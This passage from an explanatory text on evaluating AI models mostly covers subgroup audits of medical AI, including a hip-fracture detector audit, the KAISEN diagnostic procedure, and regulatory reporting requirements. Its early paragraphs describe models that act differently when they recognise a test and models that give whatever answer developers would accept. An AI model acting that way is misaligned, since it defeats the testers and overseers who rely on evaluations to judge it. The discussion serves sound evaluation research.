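A maze has only a few parts that a tester can move, but requests to a language model can differ in countless ways, and there is no agreed list of the ones that matter. Besides length, Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models responded to hedging, the order of the answers, agreement with the user, and resemblance to a particular language model's style, and they found problems with all of these. For example, adding an expression of uncertainty to correct answers lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. The researchers describe the order and style effects as new discoveries, so a list drawn up a year earlier would probably have left them out.

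Changing one property of a text also tends to change others. A longer answer may explain more, or it may spread the same information more thinly. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that when language models ranked answers to medical questions, an answer twice as long typically placed 1.31 ranks higher. The comparison controlled for the question, the judge and the model that wrote the answer, but not for quality, so some of the longer answers may have deserved their rank. There are often too many open-ended answers for people to mark, so a tester may use a language model as the judge. If the judge prefers longer answers, it can hide the same preference in the model under test or make it appear where there is none.

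For some questions, nobody can reliably check the answers. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a model that answers questions about the weather. Its developers can check its answers about temperature and rain, but not those about sunshine, because they have no measurements of it. An honest model and one that gives whatever answer the developers would accept may give the same answers to every question the developers can check. The paper proves that no training based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest model, even if all the feedback is correct.

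The same difficulty arises if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. All the test cases then share a property that cases in real use lack, so no split of the test set can distinguish the model from one that always behaves as intended. A tester can compare the model's behaviour on obviously artificial requests with its behaviour on requests taken from real use. A difference would be a warning, but the model will pass on both kinds of request if it recognises both as tests.

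## Subgroup audits before release

A developer or hospital that splits a test set into subgroups before release must then decide whether the model is fit to use. In medicine, that decision often rests on such tests alone. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) found registered prospective trials for only 34 of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by December 2025.

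*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) proposes a procedure for finding a model's worst mistakes before patients are exposed to them. It defines an algorithmic error as any output that is inaccurate or that the model reaches in a faulty way, such as correctly calling a mole malignant because of the ink beside it. By this definition, a model that relies on chest drains is making errors even when all its answers are right. A *failure mode* is a tendency to make errors under particular conditions.

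### Auditing a hip-fracture detector

Oakden-Rayner (2021), in *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*, describes an audit of a model that looks for hip fractures on x-rays from emergency departments. It is the Adelaide model that kept its AUROC of 0.99 when Badgeley and colleagues matched patients on confounding variables. The audit had these main steps:

1. Describe the task, the model, the place where people will use it and the effect it should have.
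2. List the ways each part of the system could fail, and what would happen to the patient. Engineers call this a failure modes and effects analysis.
3. Compare performance between demographic groups.
4. Compare performance between clinically important kinds of fracture that a specialist listed in advance (schema completion).
5. Review the model's mistakes for a pattern (error auditing) and compare error rates for anything suspicious.
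6. Suggest ways to reduce the risks found.

The steps follow SMACTR (scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection), Raji and colleagues' general framework for internal audits.

Across all 400 hips, half of them fractured, the model had an AUROC of 0.994 (95% confidence interval 0.988 to 0.999), compared with 0.969 (0.960 to 0.978) for five radiologists together. The researchers used the development data to choose a threshold that would match the most sensitive human reader. At that threshold, the model detected 191 of the 200 fractures and wrongly flagged one hip as fractured.

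The planned subgroups also looked reassuring. These are some of them:

| Subgroup | Hips | Model's AUROC | Radiologists' AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 160 | 0.996 | 0.979 |
| Women | 240 | 0.994 | 0.967 |
| Aged 60 to 80 | 59 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Over 80 | 225 | 0.988 | 0.967 |
| Subtle fractures | 9 | 0.964 | 0.982 |
| Severely displaced fractures | 74 | 1.000 | 0.946 |

The radiologists' scores help show which groups are simply harder. The model did slightly worse on patients over 80 than on those aged 60 to 80, but so did the radiologists. Subtle fractures were the only planned subgroup in which the radiologists did better than the model, but that subgroup had nine cases, too few to tell whether the difference is real.

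The review of errors was more informative. A radiologist noticed that hips with abnormal bones or joints were overrepresented among the mistakes, then searched all 400 images and found six such hips. They had either severe deformities of the head of the thigh bone or Paget's disease, which thickens and deforms bone. The model was wrong on three of these six, compared with ten of the 400 overall. The published counts imply that the three errors were two missed fractures and the model's only false alarm.

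With only six cases, the 95% Wilson interval for the error rate runs from 19% to 81%. But the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance alone. If ten errors fell on 400 hips at random, three or more would land among six particular hips about once in 4,600 tries. Even if the radiologist could have noticed a hundred different patterns, chance would produce one this strong only about 2% of the time. A next step would be to label the full validation set of 4,577 hips. It would contain about 70 abnormal hips if they were equally common there, but the number is probably lower because its patients were about ten years younger on average.

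The finding does not show what the model had learned. Abnormal hips may have been rare in training, or they may be hard for everyone, and the paper does not give the radiologists' error rate on these six.

The model also missed a fracture in which the bone had clearly moved out of place, and this error suggests a possible proxy. On a normal x-ray, the inner edge of the thigh bone's neck forms a smooth curve with the pelvis, called Shenton's line, which a displaced fracture usually breaks. Saliency maps suggested that the model relied on this inner edge and made little use of the outer one, even where a fracture had plainly disrupted it. In the missed case, the fragments lined up in a plausible curve. Oakden-Rayner calls this explanation speculative because it rests on one image. An auditor could test it by collecting more fractures that leave the curve looking intact. These would be conflicting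 cases for a model that treats an unbroken curve as a sign of a healthy hip.

The largest problem appeared when the researchers tested the model on 81 hips from Stanford University Hospital in California. Its AUROC was still 0.98, but at the chosen threshold it caught only 30 of 40 fractures. To catch about 97% of them, the researchers had to lower the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001, which reduced specificity from 100% to 88%.

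Oakden-Rayner could not explain the drop in sensitivity and had expected a model that kept its AUROC to keep roughly the same sensitivity. But if something about the Stanford images lowered all the scores, many fractures would fall below the threshold without any change in the AUROC. The cause of the lower scores is unknown, so the drop is not clear evidence that the model learned a proxy.

The researchers concluded that the drop in sensitivity would make the system unusable at Stanford with its original threshold. They advised that each new hospital would need to set its own threshold, and that regulators should consider requiring more thorough testing of this kind. They did not recommend using the model immediately. They planned to run a randomised trial next and hoped the audit would help them plan it.

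The audit could not cover race or ethnicity because the researchers had no data on either for the Adelaide patients. It reported results by sex, age and type of fracture but not by scanner, although the x-rays came from a wide variety of equipment. The earlier matching test partly makes up for the missing scanner subgroups.

### What to decide before looking at the results

Barocas and colleagues distinguish exploratory evaluations, which raise suspicions, from confirmatory ones, which are meant to provide conclusive evidence. The hip-fracture audit was exploratory. The researchers ran no significance tests on the subgroups and said they aimed to discover possible failures, not to prove them.

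A decision to release a model needs a confirmatory stage as well, for which the auditor should fix several things in advance. Here is an example for a detector of collapsed lungs:

| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Subgroups | Scans with and without a drain, separately for collapsed and healthy lungs |
| Metric | Sensitivity and specificity at the threshold hospitals will use |
| Smallest gap that matters | 10 percentage points |
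| Required precision | A 95% confidence interval of at most 5 points either way |
| Action | Release if the whole interval is below 10 points, retrain or restrict use if it is all above, and otherwise collect more cases |

The last row prevents a model from passing just because the test was small. Suppose the model catches 90% of 200 collapsed lungs with a drain and 86% of 200 without. The interval for the gap runs from about −2 to just over 10 points. The gap is not statistically significant, but the data do not rule out a gap large enough to matter. With the same percentages and 400 in each group, the interval would run from about −0.5 to 8.5 points, and the model would pass.

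The right metric depends on how people will use the model's output. Roy and colleagues give three examples. If a model predicts which patients will return to hospital after discharge, the main harm is failing to offer extra support to someone who needs it, so the auditor should compare missed cases across groups. For sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, the auditor should also compare missed cases, but at a fixed alarm rate, because nurses who get too many false alarms start to ignore real ones. Doctors use the predicted risk of death itself when they make decisions about intensive care and talk with families, so the most important check for that model is whether patients given a 30% risk die about 30% of the time in every group.

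The auditor also has to decide whether to test the model alone or the whole system around it. Barocas and colleagues give the example of software that identifies faces. A test that includes only images in which another program has already found a face will miss any group whose faces that program often fails to find. The hip-fracture system has a similar filter, which excludes hips containing metal implants. If the filter wrongly rejected a fractured hip, a test of the fracture model alone would not count it as a miss.

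Outside auditors may be more credible than the developer, but they can often only feed inputs to the system and observe the outputs. The developer can test each component separately and has the training data, which makes it easier to list possible proxies.

Finally, the planned action should suit the cause of the gap. In their simulations, Roy and colleagues tested two corrections that leave the original model unchanged. They measured the gap between insurance groups as the difference in sensitivity or in false-positive rate, whichever was larger. Giving each group its own threshold reduced the gap in all 48 runs, from 0.51 to 0.22 on average. Recalibrating the scores within each group made the predicted risks more accurate in 33 runs but narrowed the gap in only 19.

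Neither correction stops a model from relying on a proxy. A hospital could set a lower threshold for patients without a drain, and the model would catch more of their collapsed lungs. But if the model had learned little about lungs, this would mostly add false alarms. Retraining on cases where the proxy and the diagnosis disagree addresses the cause more directly.

### Three explanations for a clean result

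KAISEN, the audit procedure that Roy and colleagues built, includes a step for diagnosing the cause of a gap. They tested it on simulated data because they could then plant a known cause and check whether the procedure found it. They argue that an audit that finds nothing has at least three possible explanations:

- the model treats the groups alike;
- a subgroup was too small to reveal the gap;
- the auditor examined the wrong features.

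The printed result can look the same in all three cases.

The diagnostic step starts with a list of input features that the auditor suspects are proxies. It replaces the disadvantaged group's values for these features with values typical of a reference group and measures how much the model's predictions change. It also measures whether the predictions disagree with the recorded outcomes more in the disadvantaged group than elsewhere, which could mean that the group's labels are unreliable. It then compares both measurements with those from similar data with no planted problem and identifies the model, the labels or neither as the cause.

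When the list contained the right features, the diagnosis was correct in all 144 cases. The researchers then planted a model-driven gap in 48 data sets and gave the procedure a list of unrelated features. It reported no material disparity in 36 cases and attributed the gap to the labels in the other 12. All 48 results were wrong, and nothing in the output indicated this.

The 12 wrong diagnoses could do more harm than the 36 clean ones, because they would lead the developer to correct labels when the fault was in the model. When both causes were present, the procedure could name only one. It named the model in 21 cases and the labels in 27.

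These results do not show how often real audits fail in this way, since the researchers deliberately chose the wrong features. But an auditor checking an x-ray model could make the same mistake. An auditor who suspected that the model relied on pacemakers could add them to images, see no change in the scores, and clear the model even though it relied on drains.

As an easy precaution, Roy and colleagues suggest accompanying every result with a list of the features examined and the smallest gap the test could have detected. A reader could then see that a clean result covered pacemakers but not drains, or that the smallest group had only a handful of positive cases. They also recommend choosing and justifying the features before the audit begins. These precautions don't find a proxy that nobody suspected, but they make it harder to mistake a narrow test for a broad one.

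### How often developers publish subgroup results

Most published studies of medical AI do not report even basic subgroup results. The most direct survey, *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026), covered 545 studies that tested 252 commercial radiology products. Of these, 392 described the patients by sex, age or race, but only 77 (14% of the 545) reported both the number of patients in the groups and the product's performance in them. Only eight did so for race or ethnicity.

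Newer studies were not significantly more likely to report subgroup performance. The researchers also found no significant link between such reporting and funding by the manufacturer, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule one out.

They rearrange the formula for an average to show how low a group's sensitivity could be for a given overall sensitivity. If the group makes up a share x of the cases and overall sensitivity is S, its sensitivity could be as low as 1 − (1 − S)/x, or zero if this is negative. With an overall sensitivity of 84%, it could be as low as 66% for women if they make up 47% of the cases, and zero for a group that makes up 14%. The formula also applies to drains. If a fifth of collapsed lungs have no drain, a model with an overall sensitivity of 84% could catch as few as 20% of the cases without one.

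*A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) examined FDA documents for 692 devices approved between 1995 and 2023. Only 3.6% of the approvals reported race or ethnicity, and 18.4% reported age. The review counted a document as reporting age if it gave the age of the people studied, even if it didn't report how well the device worked at different ages. Bissoto and colleagues instead cite the 18.4% as the share reporting on age subgroups.

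Reporting may be improving. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers the 168 devices authorised in 2024, and 15.5% of their summaries reported race or ethnicity. According to RAPS (2025), a society for regulatory professionals, Siontis and colleagues surveyed the clinical performance studies behind FDA-authorised devices and found information on sex subgroups in 28.7% and on age subgroups in 23.2%.

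These surveys show that a hospital choosing a product usually can't see the results of subgroup tests. They can't establish how often developers run such tests, because public documents may leave out results that a manufacturer gave the regulator in confidence.

### What guidelines and regulators ask for

TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for reporting studies of clinical prediction models, includes an item on reporting performance in key subgroups. It covers only reporting and sets no standard that a model must meet.

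The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 is more specific, since its suggested subgroups include sites and equipment. OPEN MINDS's *Half of 24 FDA-Cleared Clinical AI or Machine Learning Devices for Dementia* says that guidance from the same year suggests developers report demographic data or justify leaving them out. Developers are not required to follow FDA guidance.

The EU AI Act, a binding law adopted in 2024, classes AI as high-risk if it is part of a medical device that needs outside certification. Developers of such systems must examine their data for biases that could affect health or lead to discrimination. Their instructions for use must state, where appropriate, how the system performs for the particular groups of people it is meant for. The original Act set these duties to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing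 them to August 2028 at the latest.

| Document | Subgroup results it covers | Would they reveal a technical proxy? |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Key subgroups, which the researchers choose | Only if they choose a split related to the proxy |
| FDA draft of January 2025 | Demographic groups, disease severity, sites and equipment | Often for a scanner or hospital, but not reliably for a drain |
| EU AI Act | Groups of people the system is meant for, where appropriate | Only if the proxy is more common in one of the groups |

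Demographic tables are therefore a poor way to check whether a model relies on drains or scanners. For the enlarged-heart detector that Bissoto and colleagues studied, the gap in sensitivity depended heavily on which subgroups were compared. Sensitivity was 48% for men and 46% for women, but 59% on x-rays taken with the beam passing from back to front and 46% on those taken from front to back. Part of the difference between views may be legitimate, because front-to-back x-rays magnify the heart and radiologists also find them less suitable for judging its size. Sensitivity differed even more between Black patients (60%) and white patients (43%), but the table alone does not show whether that difference came from the patients, the labels or the way the x-rays were taken.

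Some software manufacturers publish results for technical subgroups. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no results by age, sex or ethnicity for any of the products it examined in Japan, but it found results by scanner manufacturer for three of them (15%). One system for finding lung nodules had a sensitivity of 65% on GE scanners and 69% on Canon scanners, and it produced between 1.3 and 2.0 false alarms per patient, depending on the scanner manufacturer.

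Image files usually record the scanner and the view, so developers could easily add rows for both to their tables. To add a row for chest drains, someone would first have to label the images.
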